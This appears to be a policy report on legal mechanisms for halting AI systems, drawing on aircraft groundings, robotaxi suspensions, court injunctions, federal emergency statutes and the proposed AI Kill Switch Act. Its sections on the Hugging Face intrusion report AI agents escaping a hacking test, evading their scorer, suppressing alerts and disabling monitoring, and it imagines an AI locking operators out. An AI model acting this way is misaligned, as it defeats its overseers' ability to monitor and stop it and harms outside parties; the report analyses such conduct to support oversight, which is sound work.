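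On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. In both cases, a false reading from one sensor had set off MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The first regulators grounded the 737 MAX before anyone had established that this had happened in the second crash.

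| Authority | Stopped flights | Cleared the aircraft to return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 (passenger flights resumed in January 2023) |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 |

China's regulator acted on little more than the fact that two nearly new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off, less than five months apart. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted more evidence. On 12 March its acting head said that a review had found no basis for grounding the aircraft. By the next day, investigators had evidence from the wreckage about how the aircraft was configured after take-off, and better satellite data on its flight path. This evidence suggested that the two crashes might have the same cause, and that afternoon the FAA issued an emergency order grounding the aircraft.

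The order relied on 49 U.S.C. § 46105(c), which lets the head of the FAA issue an order without notice or a hearing if they believe that an emergency affecting air safety requires immediate action. The agency must then immediately start a proceeding on the emergency. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing, because stopping them in mid-flight would have been more dangerous than the original hazard, but they could not take off again.

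The FAA could also have acted earlier. After the Lion Air crash it told pilots how to counter the fault, and in December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer as many as 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. China's decision is probably the useful precedent for AI, because China acted on a pattern that had not yet been explained, and a full explanation of why a model misbehaved may take a long time.

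### What had to happen before flights resumed

The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. The FAA published its proposed conditions for resuming in August 2020, took public comments, and made the final version binding in November. Before an aircraft could carry passengers again:

- the airline had to install new software, under which MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once per event and cannot overpower the pilot;
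- mechanics had to separate some wiring and test the sensors;
- pilots had to complete new training, including time in a simulator; and
- the airline had to fly that particular aircraft without passengers.

FAA inspectors also took over the final check of each newly built 737 MAX, a job they had previously shared with Boeing. European and Chinese regulators did their own reviews, so American approval did not by itself allow the plane to fly there.

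The June 2026 order to Anthropic contained no such conditions. None of the forty AI instruments that Perez surveyed fully specifies when a halted system may run again. Such conditions also affect the decision to halt, because an official who knows what would end a suspension can impose one early, and the company can start on the repair the same day. Without them, the company has a strong reason to fight the order instead.

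### Cruise, Tesla and Waymo

Driverless cars are the closest precedent, because the thing that an agency stops is itself an AI system.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, effective immediately. Cruise could still test with a human at the wheel.

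The DMV's main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said the company had not shown them the part of the video with the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole recording. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later concluded that staff had tried to play it all, but that connection problems had probably interfered and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud.

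The suspension had no end date. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country two days later and never restarted it in California. In December 2024, General Motors gave up on robotaxis, citing the cost and the competition. Although the suspension was formally easy to reverse, it contributed to the end of Cruise's robotaxi business.

Tesla's case was much milder. In December 2023 the company recalled about two million cars, nearly all of those it had sold in the United States, because its Autopilot system did too little to make sure drivers were paying attention. The federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, had investigated for more than two years and reviewed 956 crashes. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to the recall. It sent the cars new software that added more warnings and left Autopilot running.

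A provider can change a hosted model in the same way, for every user at once, but a quick update may be inadequate. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second investigation because updated Teslas were still crashing and some of the changes worked only if owners switched them on.

In its latest action, California banned Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, from state freeways. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering construction zones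 despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no collisions or injuries.

On 11 November the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing but did not suspend them, so the company could still drive on city streets (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo then voluntarily paused freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

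The restriction could be this narrow because Waymo's cars can detect whether they are on a freeway. The order to Anthropic depended on nationality, which the company could not check. Officials who want to restrict part of an AI service need to base the restriction on something the provider can check.

### Why a permit makes suspension easy

Because a robotaxi company needs the DMV's permission to operate in California, the agency knows who runs the cars and where, and it can demand information as a condition of the permit. It can suspend or narrow the permission first and let the company contest the decision afterwards. It can also keep the suspension in place until the company shows that the problem is fixed, so any delay in producing evidence prolongs the suspension.

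US regulators cannot halt most AI models by suspending a permit, because no US law requires federal approval before a developer releases a chatbot. The exceptions are mainly products that needed permission before they contained AI, such as cars, aircraft and medical devices. This helps to explain the odd form of the order to Anthropic. The Commerce Department had no permit to withdraw, so overnight it created a requirement for a licence that Anthropic did not have.

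A permit system for models would make every developer wait for approval, including the great majority whose models never cause trouble. An agency that can easily suspend a permit can also do so for bad reasons, and, as Cruise found, a company may not survive long enough to benefit from a successful appeal. A lighter version would require developers of the most capable models to register and report incidents, and would let an agency suspend the registration on defined grounds. The agency could then act almost as quickly as under a permit system, but developers would not need approval before each release.

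### What a court requires before it orders a halt

An agency without such a power has to ask a court for an injunction. A full trial can take years, so the important stage is often the preliminary injunction, which applies until the case is decided. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court set out what a claimant must show in federal court:

1. The claimant is likely to win the case.
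2. Without the injunction, the claimant is likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money paid later could not make good.
3. The hardship to the claimant without the injunction outweighs the hardship to the other side with it.
4. The injunction is in the public interest.

*Winter* was itself about a shutdown order. Environmental groups feared that naval sonar would injure whales, and a lower court had told the Navy to switch the sonar off whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court required that harm be likely. It added that the Navy's need to train would have outweighed the harm to the whales in any case. This second point is a serious obstacle to halting an AI model that the military or the health system relies on.

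A court can order a halt before any harm has occurred, for example if engineers testify that a dam is about to burst. The claimant needs evidence that the harm is likely to occur before the trial ends. People often have strong evidence that an AI disaster would be terrible, but much weaker evidence of when it might happen.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups filed a suit in San Francisco asking a judge to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best ones on that date, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The groups also want to stop AI systems from autonomously carrying out or directing research into more capable ones.

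Much of the groups' evidence comes from the defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites a warning to Anthropic's prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company will find it awkward to dismiss a danger that its own chief executive has described in public. But Amodei's estimate has no deadline, so it is hard to use as proof that harm is likely before a verdict. The complaint's examples of past harm, such as a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police, are much better documented but much less serious. They would more naturally support an order to control agents than a ban on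 all progress.

Narrower requests fit the test better. In April 2026, Doe applied for a temporary restraining order (TRO), a very short injunction that a judge can grant before a full hearing. The application asked the court to make OpenAI cut off one ChatGPT user and check that he had not opened new accounts (Doe, 2026, *Ex Parte Application for TRO*). Doe can point to a particular person and a particular threat, and the order would place almost no burden on OpenAI.

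### California's suit against OpenAI

Four days after the nonprofits filed their suit, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court over the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which had also prompted a bill in Congress. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

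The state asks the court to:

- order OpenAI to stop the practices that the state considers unlawful;
- order it to abate (end) a public nuisance, meaning a danger or interference that affects a whole community;
- impose a civil penalty of $2,500 on each of the two defendants for every violation;
- make OpenAI return money or property that it obtained improperly; and
- make it give up any profits from the violations.

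None of these is a request to switch off or delete a particular model. The penalties depend heavily on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the penalties would total $400,000. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 hostile actions against Hugging Face. If each action were one violation, the total would be $88 million.

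For OpenAI, the order to abate the nuisance could matter more than either sum. A judge could require better monitoring or more secure test environments, or forbid certain tests until those improvements are in place. A temporary halt is feasible, since, according to the complaint, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 25 September to 1 October.

Bonta has two advantages over the nonprofits. First, the harm has already happened at least once, so the court only has to judge whether it might happen again. Second, for state-law claims, California's courts weigh the claimant's chance of winning and the harm to each side in the meantime, instead of applying the *Winter* test. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, a 1983 decision of the state's supreme court, if a public authority is reasonably likely to win under a law that provides for injunctions, courts presume that the harm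 to the public is greater. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm.

OpenAI's best defence is probably that the danger has passed. It says it has isolated its test environments more strictly, tightened internet access and added monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who says the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major lab has identified. Bonta can reply by citing OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

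Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoena mostly with public material and redacted documents. Without a permit system, he has to persuade a judge, whereas the DMV could suspend Cruise over what it saw as incomplete information.

### How far the comparison with aircraft holds

Critics of these precedents object that aircraft are a special case. Every 737 MAX had the same basic design, which the FAA had certified and Boeing's engineers understood. The agency therefore knew what it was grounding and could tell when the fault had been fixed. No American agency certifies AI models, and nobody can read a model's weights the way an engineer reads a wiring diagram.

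Part of the objection is mistaken. Copies of a model have identical weights, which makes them more alike than any two aircraft, so a flaw in one is a flaw in all of them (although the safeguards around each copy may differ). Regulators also didn't need to understand the 737 MAX's design to ground it. China grounded it because two crashes looked similar, and the FAA did so because the crashes might have shared a cause.

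Regulators did need that understanding to let the plane fly again, and here the objection is strong. The FAA could confirm that the new software read both sensors. Someone checking a repaired AI model can test only a sample of its behavior, and a classifier that blocks a known jailbreak may miss the next one. Conditions for resuming use would therefore have to rely on test results, limits on use and monitoring after release. Regulation of driverless cars already works partly this way, since the DMV restricted Waymo because of what its cars did on the road, without having to find the fault in their software.

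The lack of a certifying agency is easier to remedy, because legislators can create one, but they should not expect too much of it. The FAA had delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and the process did not catch the danger in MCAS. Legislators can also require that systems have a means of being stopped, without certifying their designs. Perez notes that in 1893 Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed, and a similar duty could apply to hosted models of any design.

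Differences between models weaken the case for stopping all of them at once. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, a federal judge blocked a moratorium on deep-water drilling partly because officials had treated every rig as suspect after one failed. An order against one model with a documented fault would be much easier to defend than the general ban the nonprofits want.

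## Emergency shutdown of a running AI system in American law

No federal statute gives anyone an emergency power over AI like the power over aircraft that let the Federal Aviation Administration ground the 737 MAX in an afternoon. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report certain incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, but Perez notes that neither law lets an official stop the model. In an emergency, the president would have to find authority in a statute written for another purpose.

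Suppose an American company's AI agent, running in a data centre in Virginia, is disabling hospital computers across the country. The company disputes the evidence and leaves the agent running. Two legal analyses consider the same three statutes that the government might use to stop it: LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from a legal research institute, and Ball and Frazier's *Kicking the Tires* (2026), a shorter article. Both focus on whether the president could require developers to submit to testing or licensing, but most of their points also apply to a shutdown.

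### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can declare a national emergency and then "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or foreign national. The emergency must concern a threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. The act does not let the president restrict personal communications or "informational materials", such as films and publications.

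The best argument for using the act is that foreign hackers might exploit the model. President Obama declared an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and President Biden relied on that declaration in 2023 when he told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. LawAI suggests that a president could similarly require American developers to pass a safety evaluation before selling subscriptions abroad.

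In the Virginia example, though, the company, the data centre and the hospitals are all American, and a fault in the company's own agent is not a threat from abroad. An order cutting off foreign subscribers would leave the agent running.

The exemption for informational materials is another obstacle. In August 2020, President Trump invoked the act against two Chinese-owned apps, TikTok and the messaging service WeChat, and federal judges blocked the resulting bans before they took effect. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington, D.C. found that the TikTok ban probably exceeded the statute, because it would restrict users' videos and personal messages. A judge in Pennsylvania also relied on the exemption. In San Francisco, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler blocked the WeChat ban mainly on free-speech grounds. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials, like TikTok videos.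 LawAI considers it unsettled whether the exemption would also cover sending a model's weights abroad.

### The Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies give priority to certain contracts and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense. National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* quotes the statutory definition of national defense, which is broad enough to include "critical infrastructure protection and restoration".

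Government lawyers could therefore argue that hospitals are critical infrastructure, that a data centre is a facility, and that the president may allocate its servers to other work. The agent would then stop because it had no servers to run on. LawAI describes a related possibility, in which the government orders unlicensed companies to prioritise other work over developing dangerous models. It also cites official guidance that the Title I powers can help the government respond to cyberattacks.

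The main obstacle to using the Defense Production Act for a shutdown is that the act exists to get things produced. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used it to obtain masks and ventilators. No administration has used the act's allocation power since the Cold War, and LawAI calls its possible use against AI developers "unprecedentedly aggressive". Defense Secretary Hegseth's threat in February to make Anthropic supply Claude was closer to the act's purpose than an order to stop supplying it would be.

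Ball and Frazier doubt that the Defense Production Act could support even compulsory testing, because most models have little connection to a specific defense effort. LawAI is more sympathetic to the government. Biden had used the act's information-gathering powers to demand test results from developers, and LawAI gave little weight to the objection that the act covers only production. But ordering a developer to shut down a system goes much further than demanding a report about it.

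### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 (47 U.S.C. § 606) dates from 1934. Under subsection (c), the president can close radio stations in a national emergency. The power extends to devices that emit electromagnetic radiation at certain frequencies and are "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress added the part about navigation in 1951, when it feared that enemy aircraft could find American cities by following broadcast signals. Subsection (d) covers wire communication facilities, but only if the president proclaims a war or the threat of one.

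Servers emit radiation, and LawAI thinks the definition of a device could arguably cover most of the computers in a data centre, but the difficulty is that servers aren't used for navigation. A data centre's cables also look like a facility for wire communication, but that argument would work only if the hospital attacks threatened to start a war. Closing the data centre would also stop everything else running in it, perhaps including the hospitals' own record systems.

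Ball and Frazier argue that relying on this act or the emergency economic powers would require a stretched interpretation, which courts would probably reject. None of the three statutes gives the president a dependable way to stop the agent in Virginia. A president might use one anyway, and the company might obey before a court could rule, as Anthropic did in June.

### California's "full shutdown" clause

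SB 1047 was the first prominent American attempt to require an off switch for AI models. California's legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. It would have covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than a set amount of computing power.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant halting the training and the operation of the model and any derivatives that the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to describe the conditions for a shutdown in its safety protocol. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed to be able to shut down the resources that customers used for models, so either company could have carried out a shutdown.

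The bill required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to consider, as appropriate, whether the shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. If an electricity company relied on the model to balance its grid, for example, the developer might have moved the company to an older version first. The bill did not specify how to weigh a blackout against the danger of leaving the model on.

SB 1047 would not have let any official order a shutdown, but the attorney general could have sued a developer and asked a judge for an injunction. Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out models by cost and size, even if they were used for harmless things, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no shutdown requirement.

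### Companies covered by the AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would go further by both requiring the switch to be built and allowing the government to order its use. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the department's agency for protecting computer networks and infrastructure.

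The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies only to companies that offer "such technology" to others and that, with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Services for purely personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

If "such technology" means one particular model, the revenue test would exclude the newest and least understood systems, because a model released this year earned nothing last year. Courts would more likely add up the revenue from all of a company's qualifying systems, but the bill would still not cover a company that has spent billions on its first model and has only just started selling it. The department could close these gaps when it revises the definitions, which it must do within 90 days and then every year. It must also consider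 how developers make weights available, so it could perhaps extend the bill to some developers of open-weight models.

Covered companies would have to be able to do four things:

- stop inference, which is the running of a trained model to produce output;
- end all users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk; and
- shut the system down.

When it writes the detailed rules, the department must consider a graded scheme. A company might start by slowing the model or giving it less computing power, then disable one capability, and suspend the whole system only if that failed. It might also switch customers to a backup or an earlier version. The department must also consider critical infrastructure in writing the rules, a task SB 1047 would have given to developers.

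### How a shutdown order would work

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but could act without their agreement. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and could include any of the four steps above.

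The company would have to preserve the weights and the telemetry (the records of what the system did) so that investigators could work out what went wrong and the company could restart the system later. Once the company confirmed that it had carried out the order, the department would have to verify this, for example through an audit or on-site inspection. The department would also have to report to Congress on the incident and the order.

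A company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force while the petition was pending, and the petition would fail automatically if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. within 60 days of the order. The bill does not specify how long an order lasts or what the company must show before it can restart the system. A company that had fixed the fault could therefore still have to negotiate an end to the order, much as Anthropic did in June.

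After notice and a hearing, penalties run up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Minor violations that a company corrects within 30 days carry no penalty. A penalty of $20 million a day would quickly ruin a company that had just reached the revenue threshold, which would take in about $1.4 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day and could afford to hold out for a while. The department could then ask the attorney general to seek a court order.

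### The Hugging Face intrusion under the bill

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill lists four kinds of covered incident, and the intrusion fits some better than others.

| Covered incident | The July intrusion | Does it fit, leaving aside the exclusion for testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaging or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down | The known accounts do not turn on agents resisting such an instruction | Probably not |
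| Unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage | OpenAI did not intend the attack, but no harm on this scale is known | Probably not |
| Concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Agents set about evading the automated program that scored them | Perhaps, if the scorer counts as a monitoring mechanism |
| A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | About 700 agents joined an attack on an outside company, apparently to learn how the scorer worked | Probably |

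All four exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this is a problem because the intrusion began in an OpenAI test of its models' hacking abilities.

The government's best reply would be that the agents left the test when they reached the open internet. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor limits to controlled environments. A court could accept either argument. OpenAI might also object that the bill is aimed at systems that companies offer to others, and at least one model involved was unreleased.

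Even if the bill had been in force and had covered the attack, an order would have come too late to stop it, because Hugging Face ended the attack before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The department could still have ordered OpenAI to halt related systems, and the duty to preserve telemetry would have helped investigators.

The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) also presents the bill as a response to the Anthropic episode. But the jailbroken Fable 5 was doing what its users asked, the known demonstration came from researchers, and nobody had shown any serious damage, so it would be hard to call the episode a covered incident. The bill might therefore apply to neither of the two cases its sponsors use to justify it.

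It would cover some much smaller incidents. If an agent disabled its monitoring during ordinary work, for example, the Secretary could treat this as a covered incident even if it harmed nobody. Congress could fix the mismatch by ending the testing exclusion as soon as a system affects computers outside the test.

### Status of the bill and a British proposal

At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If that fails, he will have to introduce it again. His position will be stronger by then, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November and will control the House from January, according to Broadband Breakfast.

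In Britain, MPs proposed an emergency shutdown power in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, named after the Labour MP who moved it, would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the trigger as a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

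The British proposal has two advantages over the American one. The minister could act on a risk before an incident occurred, and could address a data centre if the AI company was unknown or did not respond. But it is less targeted, because a data centre may serve thousands of unrelated customers. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government had rejected the idea by mid-September.

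### The argument for a dedicated power

The case for giving some American official a shutdown power has four premises:

1. An AI system could cause serious harm faster than ordinary legal procedures could stop it.
2. The company that runs the system might not stop it in time.
3. Existing law gives officials no suitable way to make the company stop.
4. A new power would do more good than harm.

The Hugging Face attack supports the claim about speed, but a private company ended it without any government order. Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, believes local measures such as unplugging a cable could have been enough for the incidents so far. But Hugging Face has skilled security staff, whereas a small hospital might not notice an intrusion for days.

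Ball and Frazier would deal with that weakness by helping defenders. In their voluntary scheme, government testers would examine a new model for two or three weeks before its release and warn those at risk. If CISA's director concluded that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, the agency could use an existing fund to help defenders find and repair their weak points. Such help would be useful even if the attacker used a foreign model that no American official could stop. It would not do much once an attack was spreading faster than people could repair their systems, so it would work better alongside a shutdown power than as a replacement for one.

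Vermeer also gives the best reason to doubt that companies will stop their systems in time. He told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", because a shutdown costs a company money and helps its competitors. No American developer is known to have knowingly left a model running while it did serious damage. The nearest example is the government's disputed claim that Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5. The concern that companies will act too late is therefore plausible but largely untested. That is a stronger reason to require companies to be able to stop their systems than to let officials routinely decide when they should.

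The weakness of the three emergency statutes supports the claim about existing law. In June, the government used export controls, which were little better suited to the task. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the United States has neither a trusted process for assessing frontier models nor proportionate remedies for the problems it finds. Rozenshtein concludes that if the government wants to switch models on and off, Congress must write meaningful standards and define a process.

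### What kind of power the supporters want

Supporters of such a power disagree about its form. Two days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that a third-party assessment had found unacceptably dangerous. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* lists the risks he wanted outsiders to test for: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that fines should depend on a developer's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Such fines would be harder for a very large company to absorb than the flat daily amounts in the Kill Switch Act.

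Amodei's proposal focuses on deployment, so officials would often act before the public could use a model, whereas the Kill Switch Act requires an incident first. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. That suspicion is reasonable, since a rich company can pay for compliance more easily than a new one, but it is a stronger reason to look closely at who the rules would cover than to reject outside testing.

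Maldonado would let a company try to repair a fault first, and would require written notice and a right of appeal. Before restricting a hosted American model, officials would also have to show that open-weight or foreign models do not already offer the dangerous capability. This test would prevent shutdowns that achieve nothing, and it makes more sense for jailbreaks than for runaway agents. It is a poor test for a runaway agent because the danger comes from what the agent is doing, even if many other models could do the same.

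Perez thinks the phrase "kill switch" makes an institutional problem sound like an engineering one. He would require a stop mechanism at every point where someone could halt an agent. He would also let authorities give emergency orders to the companies that supply the infrastructure, whereas the Kill Switch Act applies only to the company that operates or offers the system. In the Virginia example, officials could then have given the order to the data centre when the AI company refused. Perez also wants backup arrangements for when a stop fails, and enforceable access to evidence for regulators and independent evaluators.

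Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, are more sceptical of the current proposals. They warn that lawmakers have left dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off, and when its use would be justified. The Kill Switch Act specifies who would use it and lists the actions covered, but their criticism about when its use would be justified is the hardest to answer.

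### Abuse against disfavoured companies

An administration could use a shutdown power to punish a company it dislikes. This worry is realistic because a federal judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising it. According to Rozenshtein, Hegseth wrote after the June order that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have expelled the company. Amodei asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

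Supporters can reply that the Kill Switch Act would restrain officials more than the June letter did. The Secretary would need an actual incident, and would have to choose a proportionate measure and explain the decision to Congress. But the Secretary alone would determine whether an incident had occurred, and would then hear the company's first appeal. The bill would also exempt the non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws, which could make it hard for outsiders to compare how the department treats different companies.

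An independent technical finding, as Amodei proposes, would help. In an emergency, the Secretary could act first and obtain the finding within a few days, and the order would lapse if the finding did not support the shutdown. The bill also leaves Commerce free to send another export-control letter, so an administration that disliked the safeguards could avoid them. Congress would need to restrict such letters as well to make the new procedure the only one.

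### Attackers and the switch

Some security specialists fear hackers would take over the switch. An opinion article in CyberScoop compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that gave the US government a way to decrypt people's calls. The article argues that a mandatory control could create a new vulnerability throughout the country's digital infrastructure. It recommends compulsory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules instead. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its headline and opens with an imagined AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it.

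The Clipper comparison is only partly fair. Clipper depended on the government holding copies of the decryption keys, while the Kill Switch Act leaves the controls with the company, which would use them when ordered to. Developers of hosted models already have such controls, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew two models within hours. The objection is much stronger against a design that Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, described to Hall, in which data-centre chips would stop unless they received a message from the authorities every minute. An attacker who blocked the messages could turn off every chip that depended on them.

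Whether a locked-out company could carry out an order is a different question, and a legal power cannot settle it.

### Vague triggers

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario very broadly. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) summarises it as a risky action that the developer did not intend, but the bill's text is looser and requires only that the system pursue an unintended goal. Its non-exhaustive examples include disobeying instructions in a "high-stakes context" and changing safety restrictions without permission. A customer-service agent that gave out refunds to get good reviews might qualify.

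The duty to act proportionately would protect that agent's developer from a total shutdown, but not from a dispute over a milder order. The department could not easily narrow the definition of "covered incident" on its own, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" but not that one.

California's SB 53 has better wording. It requires a developer to report a model that uses deception to subvert its controls only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". It would be odd if the federal government could shut down a model on less evidence than California requires before a developer must report one. A similar threshold in the Kill Switch Act would exclude the refunds but still cover an agent that sabotaged its own monitoring to attack a hospital.

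### Loss of trust abroad

Foreign customers may hesitate to depend on a model that an American official can turn off. CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations, reports that the June shutdown angered Europeans. The Kill Switch Act would do little to reassure them because it does not require officials to consult allied governments. A foreign customer, such as a hospital in Lyon, would learn of an order only after the Secretary had issued it.

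The bill's supporters think that safety controls will help American companies sell AI. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," says Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network in the sponsors' announcement. The comparison leaves out who controls the brakes. A foreign hospital might welcome them but prefer that Washington not operate them. The hospital already faces that risk under export controls, which have no published trigger. It would be better off with a narrow power that started with partial measures and moved essential users to an earlier model before a shutdown. The bill tells the department to consider both ideas when it writes the rules, but does not require the Secretary to give anyone time to switch.

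## Orders to delete a model

A deletion order requires its recipient to destroy a model or algorithm, usually because the recipient built it from unlawfully obtained data. An emergency shutdown, by contrast, leaves a model's weights intact, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require the company to preserve them. Most known deletion orders come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices.

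Lawyers also call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after the older rule that a wrongdoer must give up the profits of a wrong. The law professor Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025) gives the example of an embezzler who puts $100,000 of an employer's money into a property that rises in value to $150,000. The employer may be entitled to the whole property. Deleting only the data would leave an AI company with most of its gain, because a trained model runs without its training data. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that companies that collect data illegally "should not be able to profit from either the data or any algorithm" developed with it (quoted in Mintz, *Algorithmic Disgorgement*).

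### The FTC's cases from 2019 to 2024

The first case concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used a Facebook app to collect information about more than 50 million people. The app told users it would not collect anything that identified them. In November 2019, when the company had already shut down, the FTC's *Final Order* required it to delete the data and everything it had made wholly or partly from that data, "including any algorithms or equations". The company had ten days to do this from the date the order took effect, and thirty days to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. If British investigators held some of the data, the ten days would start when they returned it.

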